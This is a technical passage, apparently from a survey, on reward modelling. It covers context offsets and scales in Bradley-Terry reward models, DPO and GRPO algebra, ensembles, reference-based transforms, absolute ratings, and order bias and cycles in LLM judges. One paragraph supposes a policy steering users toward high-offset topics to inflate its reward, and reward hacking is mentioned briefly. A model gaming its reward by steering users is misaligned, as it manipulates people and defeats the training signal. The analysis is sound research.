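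Checking whether the offsets are correct requires ratings of single responses. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared six reward models with the human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores but practically none of the variance in the human ratings. The free offset can't fully explain this gap, because three of the six models were trained on ratings, which do constrain the offset.

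In HelpSteer, an older dataset, the raters did find the responses to some prompts better overall. When each prompt's responses were split in half, the mean human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.38. When a reward model's mean score replaced the human rating for one half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The offsets seem to contain some real information about quality, along with a good deal of variation that human raters don't share.

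Some methods fix the offset by convention, as DPO does by treating β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the reward r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this choice makes the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's responses equal 1 in every context, since the probabilities under π must sum to 1. If β is 1 and a context has two responses that are equally likely under the starting model and whose rewards differ by 1, those rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. In the simplest version of their analysis, Han and colleagues instead make the rewards in each context sum to zero, which would give 0.5 and −0.5. Both conventions make the fitting problem well defined without adding any information about which contexts have the better responses.

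### A small gap or a noisy annotator

Labels determine the size of a reward gap only because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from a more general one, and one of the assumptions it needs is that the noise has a scale of exactly 1. With a scale of q, the probability becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ( ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ) / q )

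Doubling both the rewards and the noise q leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise from labellers' choices. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), labellers get a pair right 90% of the time. Doubling their noise reduces this to 75%, as would halving the reward gap. Someone who sees only the 75% can't tell whether the responses have similar rewards or the labellers are careless.

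Comparisons without noise would tell us even less about the rewards. A labeller who never makes mistakes picks the better response whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 10, so their choices show only the order. Errors become rarer as the gap widens, so the error rate can be used to work out the size of the gap, but only if we know the formula that connects them. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise form of the noise.

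If q is the same everywhere, the comparisons leave only one unit undetermined for the whole model, and any convention can set it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which estimates how a person weighs several kinds of reward, requires the weights to sum to 1. If the labels give weight-to-noise ratios of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the noise scale is 0.25.

The noise probably varies by context, however. Annotators should agree more often about answers to an arithmetic problem than about poems, and they may read a long technical answer less carefully than a short one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore gives each prompt its own noise scale q(x), and notes that multiplying q(x) and all the rewards for that prompt by the same positive number changes none of the probabilities. With this noise scale, comparisons within a prompt determine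 neither the unit of reward nor its zero point.

Suppose two contexts each have a pair of responses with a true gap of 1. In the first, q is 0.5 and the better response wins 88.1% of the time. In the second, q is 2 and the better response wins 62.2% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fits gaps of 2 and 0.5, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from the annotators. More labels would only make these estimates of the gap divided by q more precise.

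### Why two anchor labels suffice

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gaussian model described earlier, in which a comparison depends on the responses' mean rewards and standard deviations only through the ratio (μ1 − μ2) / √(s1² + s2²). Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, does not change this ratio. When all comparisons stay within a context, the constant and the multiplier can differ from one context to the next.

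Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each response on its own: does its quality exceed a low threshold τ1, and does it exceed a higher threshold τ2? Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of a yes. In the Gaussian model, q1 = Φ( (μ − τ1) / s ), where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution, and likewise for q2. Applying the inverse of Φ to each probability gives two numbers z1 and z2 with

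μ − τ1 = s·z1 and μ − τ2 = s·z2

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2), and then μ = τ1 + s·z1

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", and that 84.1% of annotators call a response acceptable and 30.9% call it good. Then z1 = 1 and z2 = −0.5, so s = 1/1.5 = 0.67 and μ = 0.67. With the first question alone, we would know only that μ equals s, so both could be 0.67 or both could be 10. The second threshold lets us determine the spread because its distance from the first is known.

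The anchor probabilities are enough to determine both quantities, so comparisons only make the estimates more precise. This assumes that annotators apply the same thresholds in every context and that rewards are Gaussian. A third threshold would give three equations for two unknowns, which would make the Gaussian assumption testable.

In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or a language-model judge, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of its scores. This departs from the theory in two ways. First, a reward model trained on comparisons has its own undetermined offsets, which pass into the anchors. Second, each threshold is a single cut-off score that gives each response one fixed label, so the anchor labels contain no disagreement between people for s to measure.

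The method improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing between responses to the same prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset, accuracy rose from 73.2% for the plain Gaussian model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of the gain may be knowledge copied from the stronger model that supplied the anchors. Such a test also can't show whether the zero point and unit now match across contexts, because it never compares responses across contexts.

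### Uses that the offset leaves alone

The table sorts the main uses of a reward model by what happens when someone adds c(x) to its scores or multiplies them by a positive number k(x). It extends a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, which covers only adding c(x).

| Use | Adding c(x) | Multiplying by k(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between responses to one context, including best-of-n | No effect | No effect |
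| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and DPO | No effect on the optimum | Changes the optimum |
| Advantages with the group mean subtracted | No effect | Changes their size |
| Average scores of two systems on the same prompts | Cancels | Can change the winner |
| Average scores on different sets of prompts | Can change the winner | Can change the winner |
| Accepting responses above one threshold | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
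| Keeping the top-scoring share of a dataset | Changes what is kept | Changes what is kept |

Best-of-n is the simplest case. Adding the same number to all n scores leaves the highest one highest.

For reinforcement learning, define a candidate policy by

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

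r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r turns the penalised objective in context x into

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x) )

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is greatest when π = π*, where the divergence is zero, so π* is the optimum. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β). This factor cancels, leaving π* unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the context.

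The same algebra lets DPO avoid computing the term β log Z(x), which would be impractical because Z(x) sums over every possible response. The term is a context offset, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's.

An offset can still make the optimum harder to reach. A basic policy-gradient method raises the log probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score. If two responses score 102 and 101, the method raises both strongly, even though only the difference of 1 is informative. The offset's effect averages to zero over many samples, because probabilities must sum to 1, but it adds noise to every step. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. Earlier systems addressed the problem by subtracting either the score of a human-written answer or a learned estimate of the average score.

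Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, removes the offset. It samples several responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean score. Adding c(x) shifts each score and the mean equally, so the advantage stays the same. The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels k(x). However, a prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores then influences training as much as one whose responses have widely different scores.

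These results assume that the policy doesn't affect which contexts it receives. In a long conversation it does, because each reply becomes part of the next context. If the reward model scores every turn and training maximises the total, a policy can increase its reward by steering users towards topics with high offsets c(x). Potential shaping would be harmless here because it subtracts on leaving a state what it added on entering, but arbitrary offsets at each turn don't cancel in this way.

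### Uses that depend on the offset

Filtering can go wrong even when the scores fit the comparison labels. If two responses to one prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, two responses to another score 1.5 and 0.5, and the developer keeps the best two of the four, the developer keeps the better response to each prompt. Adding 2 to both scores for the second prompt fits the labels equally well, but those scores become 3.5 and 2.5, so the developer keeps both responses to the second prompt and neither response to the first.

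Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect on 1,512 HelpSteer responses. They scored the responses with each of six reward models and kept the top 30%. Then they subtracted from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction changes only the offset, so the ranking within each prompt stayed the same. But it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, and the average human rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It is not yet known whether such differences matter for a model trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test, two judges showed no preference between models trained on the two kinds of selection.

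Thresholds have the same weakness. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may contain better responses, which would justify part of the increase, but the scores alone can't show how much.

When two systems answer different prompts, the difference between their average scores includes the difference between the prompts' average offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a set of prompts at the median length and found that every released reward model they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the halves. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ranked five language models by average score after giving each a random mix of prompts. Depending on the reward model,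 this ranking differed from the one based on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of 20 trials. A developer can avoid the problem by testing every system on the same prompts.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that offsets also interfere with taking the median or minimum score from several reward models, because each model may have a different c(x).

### How a varying scale changes the optimum

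Multiplying the rewards in context x by k(x) has the same effect as replacing β with β/k(x), so each context gets its own penalty. In the example with fitted gaps of 2 and 0.5, suppose β is 1 and the starting model chooses each response half the time. The optimal policy then picks the better response 88.1% of the time in the context with consistent annotators and 62.2% of the time in the other. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about eleven times larger in the first context, even though the responses differ in quality by the same amount in both. Tuning β can't correct this, because the same β applies to both contexts.

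When noisy labels keep the policy close to the starting model, whether this needs correcting depends on the source of the noise. If annotators are inconsistent because it is unclear which response is better, staying close is sensible. If they were tired or the instructions were vague, the policy learns too little in the contexts where the labelling was poor. Comparison labels look the same in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a second round of labels from more careful annotators.

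## Making scores comparable across contexts

Context offsets need fixing only when the result depends on where each context's zero lies, as it does when applying a threshold or taking the minimum of several models' scores. One approach is to use a convention, such as giving the average response to every prompt a score of zero. This takes little work and is often sufficient for combining reward models. But choosing the best responses across different prompts requires new information about which prompts have better responses.

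### Penalising the sum of each pair's scores

Different reward models make different mistakes, so developers sometimes train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. A cautious rule gives each response the lowest score that any member assigns it, so that one member's error can't make a bad response look good. However, adding a constant to all of a member's scores in a context doesn't change how that member compares responses, but it can change which response has the higher minimum. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and a second model scores them 0 and 0.5. Both responses have a minimum of 0, so they tie. If we add 1 to both of the second model's scores, the minimums become 1 and 0, and the first response wins.

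| Added to the second model's scores | Second model's scores | Minimum for each response | Mean for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| +10 | 10 and 10.5 | 1 and 0 | 5.5 and 5.25 |
| −10 | −10 and −9.5 | −10 and −9.5 | −4.5 and −4.75 |

All three versions of the second model fit the comparison labels equally well. Under the minimum rule, the responses tie in the first row, the first response wins in the second, and the second response wins in the third. The mean favours the first response by 0.25 in every row. Another cautious rule, subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean, has the same weakness as the minimum and is identical to it when there are two models.

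Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset by adding a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) ) + η · ( r(x, y+) + r(x, y−) )²

where η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum. If each context has one pair, a flexible model can bring the sum to zero without changing the gap. In the example, the first model's scores become 0.5 and −0.5 and the second's become −0.25 and 0.25. The minimums are then −0.25 and −0.5, so the first response wins whatever offsets the models started with.

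If a context has several pairs, usually no single offset makes every pairwise sum zero. For example, three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have pairwise sums of 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each score reduces the sums to 1, 0 and −1. The remaining penalty then pulls the scores towards one another, which is a reason to keep η small.

The penalty sets the average score of each training pair to zero by convention, regardless of how good the answers are. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones therefore both average zero. If the score gap within each pair is also the same, the better useless answer gets the same score as the better excellent one and passes the same threshold.

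Even for ensembles, taking the mean without the penalty may be enough. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used them for best-of-n sampling. The mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives, although cautious rules did slightly better for summarisation with the smaller reward models. With the largest reward models, averaging five separately pretrained ones produced summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same data, so the absolute figures may be too high.

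When scores are averaged, a model whose scores are twice as spread out has twice the influence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore subtracts a constant from each judge's scores and divides by another, using separate calibration data. It warns that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them, and that the conversion may have to be learned against a common target. The paper also separates a judge's offset for a prompt from errors that vary between responses. If all the judges share an error that varies between responses, it can change which response wins. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this when they trained a chatbot against an ensemble whose members all scored lists too high, an error that correcting the offsets would not have removed. About half of the chatbot's answers came to contain lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference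 data.

### Measuring each response against a reference

Another convention scores each response by its chance of beating a reference response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference y₀. They want the trained policy to favour responses in proportion to their chance of being good:

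π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β controls how strongly the policy favours good responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β and a reward u leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(u/β). The two expressions match if u = log P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that y beats y₀ is σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ), so the reward to use is

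u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) )

The context offset cancels because both responses belong to the same context.

The transformed reward u rises almost as fast as the raw reward r well below the reference, and is nearly flat well above it. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on r with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. For two responses that score 3 and 2 points below the reference, the factors are 2.7 with r and 2.5 with u. The transformed reward therefore concentrates training on poor responses. It also does little to push the policy toward very high scores, where the reward model may be unreliable.

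The logarithm is useful when a response has to meet several standards. Adding the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the product of two probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless, so the sum acts as a logical AND. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good on each property, while response B has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw rewards, measured from the references, both sum to 4.39. But A has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and B has a 45% chance, so the sum of the transformed rewards is higher for A. The judgements may not be independent, for instance if an annotator who misreads a response misjudges it on both properties.

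Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained one reward model for each property, then compared the sum of the transformed rewards with the best weighted sum of the raw ones. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median response on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also did better in best-of-n sampling and after light reinforcement learning, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, so much of the gain probably comes from the logical AND. But the scoring rule favoured the method, because a response had to pass both tests to win, and the transformed sum rewards doing well on both.

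In the researchers' helpfulness experiments, neither half of the transformation improved results on its own. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as expected, since an offset doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw scores made results worse. This amounts to using zero as the reference for every prompt, and zero has no fixed meaning when each prompt has its own offset.

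The reference determines what the scores mean. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that", which is about equally harmless after most prompts. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. A helpfulness score therefore depends on how well the starting model handles the prompt. If the model writes 64 wrong answers to a hard question, the least bad of them will still score above the reference.

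Subtracting a reference score doesn't correct for differences in how widely scores vary within each prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank differed between prompts. A score one point above the reference could be exceptional for one prompt and ordinary for another. Converting scores to percentiles within each prompt would remove this difference, but it would also give every prompt the same distribution of scores, however good its responses were.

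For these reasons, the method suits reinforcement learning with several rewards better than it suits filtering a dataset. In the filtering test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, subtracting reference scores made the selection worse, probably because it removed some information about which prompts had the better responses.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators could supply that information by comparing answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason. Cross-prompt comparisons should reduce labelling errors, because responses to one prompt are often so similar in quality that annotators easily misjudge which is better. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, since some prompts get better answers than others.

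Suppose rewards within each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, the prompts' average rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1.5, and annotators pick the better response with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the gap between the two rewards. The gap between two responses to the same prompt then has a variance of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. For responses to different prompts, the gap has a variance of 2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 4, and annotators label 77.8% correctly. Sun and colleagues give these percentages for variances of 1 and 4 in the reward of a single response. By their formula, the gap has twice that variance, so the correct figures for their case are 72.5% and about 83%, though the error doesn't affect the argument. They also prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, random pairs from different prompts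 are on average at least as easy to label as random pairs from the same prompt.

More accurate labels don't necessarily teach the model more about ranking responses to one prompt. In the example, three-quarters of the variance in the cross-prompt gaps comes from differences between the prompts' averages. If accuracy explains both why some prompts get better answers and why some answers to the same prompt are better than others, the labels help the model compare responses across prompts and within one. If the averages differ for unrelated reasons, the model mostly learns how the averages differ.

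In Sun and colleagues' simulations, cross-prompt labels improved best-of-n selection within prompts. The gains were large when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, as random pairs tend to be, and small when they were the best and worst of ten.

These results don't show that people can make such comparisons, because the labels came from an existing reward model. That model can compare an answer about tax with an answer about the sky as easily as it can compare two answers about tax. If its offsets were partly arbitrary, the new models learned to copy them.

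The score gaps between responses to different prompts may also be wider for reward models than for people. If a share S of the variance in scores lies between prompts, the gap between two random responses has 1/(1 − S) times as much variance when they answer different prompts as when they answer the same one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found shares of 34% to 64% in reward models' scores, which would give cross-prompt gaps 1.5 to 2.8 times the variance of within-prompt gaps. The share in human ratings was close to zero, so on similar data, cross-prompt pairs would be hardly any easier for human annotators to judge, and annotators would have to read two prompts instead of one.

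According to *Reviving The Classics* (2025), the method assumes that people compare responses on a single scale that applies to every prompt. For the labels to help with new prompts, the reward must also change smoothly from one prompt to another. Changing one word of a prompt without altering its meaning should hardly affect which responses are helpful, so comparing responses to near-identical prompts is fairly safe. It is much less clear whether a flawless answer to an easy question is better than a decent answer to a hard one. The labelling instructions would have to specify how to decide, for example by which response does more of what its user needed.

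A developer can test the assumption on a small scale by combining labels from comparisons within and across prompts. Suppose A1 and A2 answer one question, B1 answers another, and annotators prefer A1 to A2 73.1% of the time. If they choose A2 over B1 half the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose A1 over B1 73.1% of the time. The prediction would fail if annotators chose the response to whichever question interested them more, because they would then choose A1 over B1 only half the time, just as they did A2.

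A fixed bonus for interesting questions would pass this test, because it acts as an offset. To detect it, the developer could pair answers from different subjects that experts consider equally good, and check whether one subject wins much more than half the time. The trial is worth running before buying a large number of labels. If the model can't infer offsets from the prompts, joining 50,000 contexts into one comparison graph takes at least 49,999 cross-prompt pairs.

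### Adding absolute ratings

An absolute rating places a single response on a fixed scale, for example from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). If raters use the scale the same way in every context, ratings fix both the zero point and the unit. The two anchor questions described earlier are a coarse version of this.

Ratings and preferences seem about equally good for learning to rank responses to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses, then used them to train reward models with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench.

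| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The sampling error is roughly half a point, so the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 means little and the advantage of 93.7 is modest. A plausible reason for that advantage is that preferences add detail that ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

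However, training on ratings first and preferences second loses the common scale. The rating model's scores were mostly between 0 and 4. The researchers' best final model, which moved the weights further in the direction of preference training, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65. The second stage used only differences between scores, so nothing in its loss kept them on the rating scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend rating models for filtering responses by an absolute threshold.

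Training on both kinds of label avoids this problem. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attach two output layers to one network. One is trained on preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other is trained to predict ratings of several qualities by minimising the squared error. On prompts from a different source than the training data, responses selected with the joint model scored higher on a separate, larger reward model than those selected with a preference model alone. The preference output did about as well by itself as when averaged with the predicted ratings, so sharing the network seems to have improved the preference output.

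They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the average predicted rating is at least c times the preference score minus a constant ε. This does not make preference scores comparable across prompts, because the bound may be loose if ε is large, and a higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a higher rating. The preference loss still ignores offsets, so a developer who needs a threshold should apply it to the rating output.

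*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that uses a similar mixture. It reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and then ranks them. Its training rewards correct rankings and accurate scores, with a small penalty when the ranking contradicts the scores. In 78% of training groups, every sampled verdict preferred the same response, so the ranking reward could not distinguish between the verdicts. The reward for accurate scores still could.

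The best mix of ratings and comparisons depends on what each costs and which errors matter. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the response and a fixed threshold that the model learns, which puts both kinds of label on one scale. In simulations with 100 items, equal label costs and a simple measure of accuracy, comparisons alone did slightly better than the mixture.

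They then counted each comparison as eight ratings against the budget, gave the best items more weight in the accuracy measure, and used early ratings to decide which top items to compare. With the largest budget, mixing ratings and comparisons raised the weighted correlation with the true scores from about 0.6 to over 0.9. Any split that gave at least 10% of the budget to each kind of label worked about as well. These simulations compared items from a single pool, so they don't test whether ratings repair offsets between prompts. A few ratings might help with this, because in the model each rating links a response to a threshold that all contexts share.

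In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on comparing responses across prompts. They took real chatbot conversations and had a language model rate each user's satisfaction from 1 to 4, based on the user's next message. Their reward model learns the probability that the rating exceeds each of 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give a score of 2.6.

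To test the model, they gathered 948 responses to different prompts, each followed by positive or negative feedback, and measured how often a response with positive feedback outscored one with negative feedback. Their model clearly beat several Bradley-Terry models, but it had an advantage because the training and test labels came from the same procedure. On RewardBench it scored 86.0, lower than most of the other models.

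The same study shows how absolute feedback can produce wrong offsets. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, which made good responses to such prompts look bad. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these labels among about 186,000. When they skipped this step for a smaller version of the model, its accuracy on prompts that should be refused fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Raters can also differ in strictness, so if each one handles a different subject, these differences will look like differences between contexts. Assigning raters to subjects at random, and having several of them rate some of the same responses, makes differences in strictness visible.

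The best-supported way for developers to set thresholds or filters across prompts is to rate some responses from every kind of context and train on ratings and preferences together. None of these studies tests whether training on both selects better responses across prompts than training on ratings alone, so developers should compare the two on held-out human ratings.

| Procedure | What it assumes | Sign of failure |
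|---|---|---|
| Penalise the sum of each pair's scores | A zero at the average of each pair is good enough for the purpose | Good and bad sets of responses get the same average score, or gaps shrink as η rises |
| Subtract a reference score and apply the log-sigmoid | The reference is about equally good in every context, and judgements of different properties are independent | Nearly all responses to some prompts are far above the reference, so their transformed scores hardly differ |
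| Compare answers to different prompts | Annotators can apply one standard to different questions | Annotators agree much less than on same-prompt pairs, or one subject wins even when experts call the answers equal |
| Add absolute ratings | Raters use the scale the same way in every context | Ratings of the same responses shift when different raters score them |

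## Checking for order effects and cycles

A reward model that scores each response separately is swap-consistent and transitive by construction, whether or not its scores are right. Write g(y1, y2) for the reward gap between two responses in the same context. Swapping them only reverses its sign, and for any three responses A, B and C,

g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) = 0

because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Three positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so A cannot beat B while B beats C and C beats A. Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, and may score the same response differently on another run. The guarantee then holds only if the program scores each response once and reuses the number.

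A judge that reads both responses together may change its preference when their order is swapped, and its preferences across several pairs may form a cycle, because the network receives each order and each pair as a separate input. Anyone who uses such a judge to label data or supply rewards therefore has to measure both problems.

### Running both orders

In the swap test, the judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. A consistent judge picks the same response both times. Picking the first slot both times shows primacy, and picking the second slot both times shows recency. A judge that guessed at random would change its pick on about half the pairs.

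Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges 1,200 pairs of news summaries each. They kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length because the judges otherwise tended to favour the longer summary. When the judges had to name a winner, the reversal rate ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

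The favoured slot depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. With the article below them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A developer who changes the prompt template should therefore repeat the test.

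Newer judges have shown much smaller order effects, at least on easier pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They measured how often verdicts changed when the two responses were swapped, then subtracted how often they changed when the same prompt was sent again, so that ordinary randomness would not count as an order effect. The remaining effect was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

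The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight showed position bias of up to 24 points, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. These models cost far less than the 2026 language-model judges, so they are tempting for labelling large datasets.

The two studies differ in the age of the judges and in how close the pairs were. The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study had similar lengths and nearly the same content. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency rates often matter least for recovering a ranking. A reversal rate therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs. In reinforcement learning, all the responses come from one language model, so the pairs are often close, and a developer should run the test on pairs like those.

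A judge can have little net position bias and still often reverse its verdict when the responses swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first slot. Across 21 judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure is half the difference between the primacy and recency rates, so the two can cancel. In the summary experiment, with the article below the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b had a primacy rate of 11.3% and a recency rate of 12.3%. Its net bias was 0.005, but it reversed its verdict on almost a quarter of the pairs.

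Other judges strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. It picked the second position in both orders in 794 of them and the first position in both orders in one.

The way a program reads the judge's verdict can also distort the test. One method saves compute by reading only the probabilities for the judge's first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this overstated position bias in every condition they tried. Three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict from the first token on those pairs returned whichever response came first. The method changed measured position bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy check would usually miss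 the fault.

If one response is better, a judge that reverses its verdict when the responses are swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. Any judge's accuracy on such pairs, averaged over both orders, is therefore 50%. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used only one order and found 47% to 51% agreement with the reference answers on these pairs. More informatively, the four judges agreed with the reference only 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where they did not reverse their verdict.

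### Running every triple

To test transitivity, a developer has the judge compare every pair of responses to a context and counts the triples that form a cycle. Eight responses make 28 pairs and 56 triples. The three verdicts in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random guessing gives a cycle rate of 25%.

Order effects need fixing before checking for cycles, because they can create cycles or hide them. For example, a judge might always pick the response shown first, regardless of content. If A is shown before B, B before C and C before A, its choices form a cycle. If A is shown before C instead, its choices form a consistent ranking.

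Recent studies count cycles in different ways. Zarei and colleagues used only triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents on one criterion at a time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, leaves out some triples that cannot form a cycle, which raises the cycle rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, counted groups of four responses that contained at least one cycle.

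| Study | What the rate counts | Result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | Triples that survive the swap test | 0% to 1.7% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triples judged for coherence | 0.8% to 4.1% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Triples, minus some that cannot cycle | 4.7% to 15.3% | Over 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | Groups of four with any cycle | 5% to 9% | 62.5% without ties |

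All these rates are well below chance. Among the judges Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 8.2%. The low figures in the first row come from a favourable selection, since only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples in each setting passed the swap test.

Gupta and Kumar emphasise that between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and criterion. These shares are high largely because each document has 56 triples. If each triple independently had a 0.8% chance of being cyclic, 36% of documents would contain a cycle, and the judge with that rate had cycles in 33%. Mistral-Small's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. At its rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would have appeared in about 90% of documents, but only half had any, and the worst document had 17 cyclic triples out of 56. Some clustering is inevitable, because one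 wrong verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles. Still, a developer can count the cycles in each context to find the ones worth labelling by hand.

A count of cycles also doesn't measure how strong each contradiction is. Suppose a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that a 49% chance of A beating C adds as much to a simple count as a 0% chance, and proposes a graded measure for judges that return probabilities.

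### How contradictions affect training

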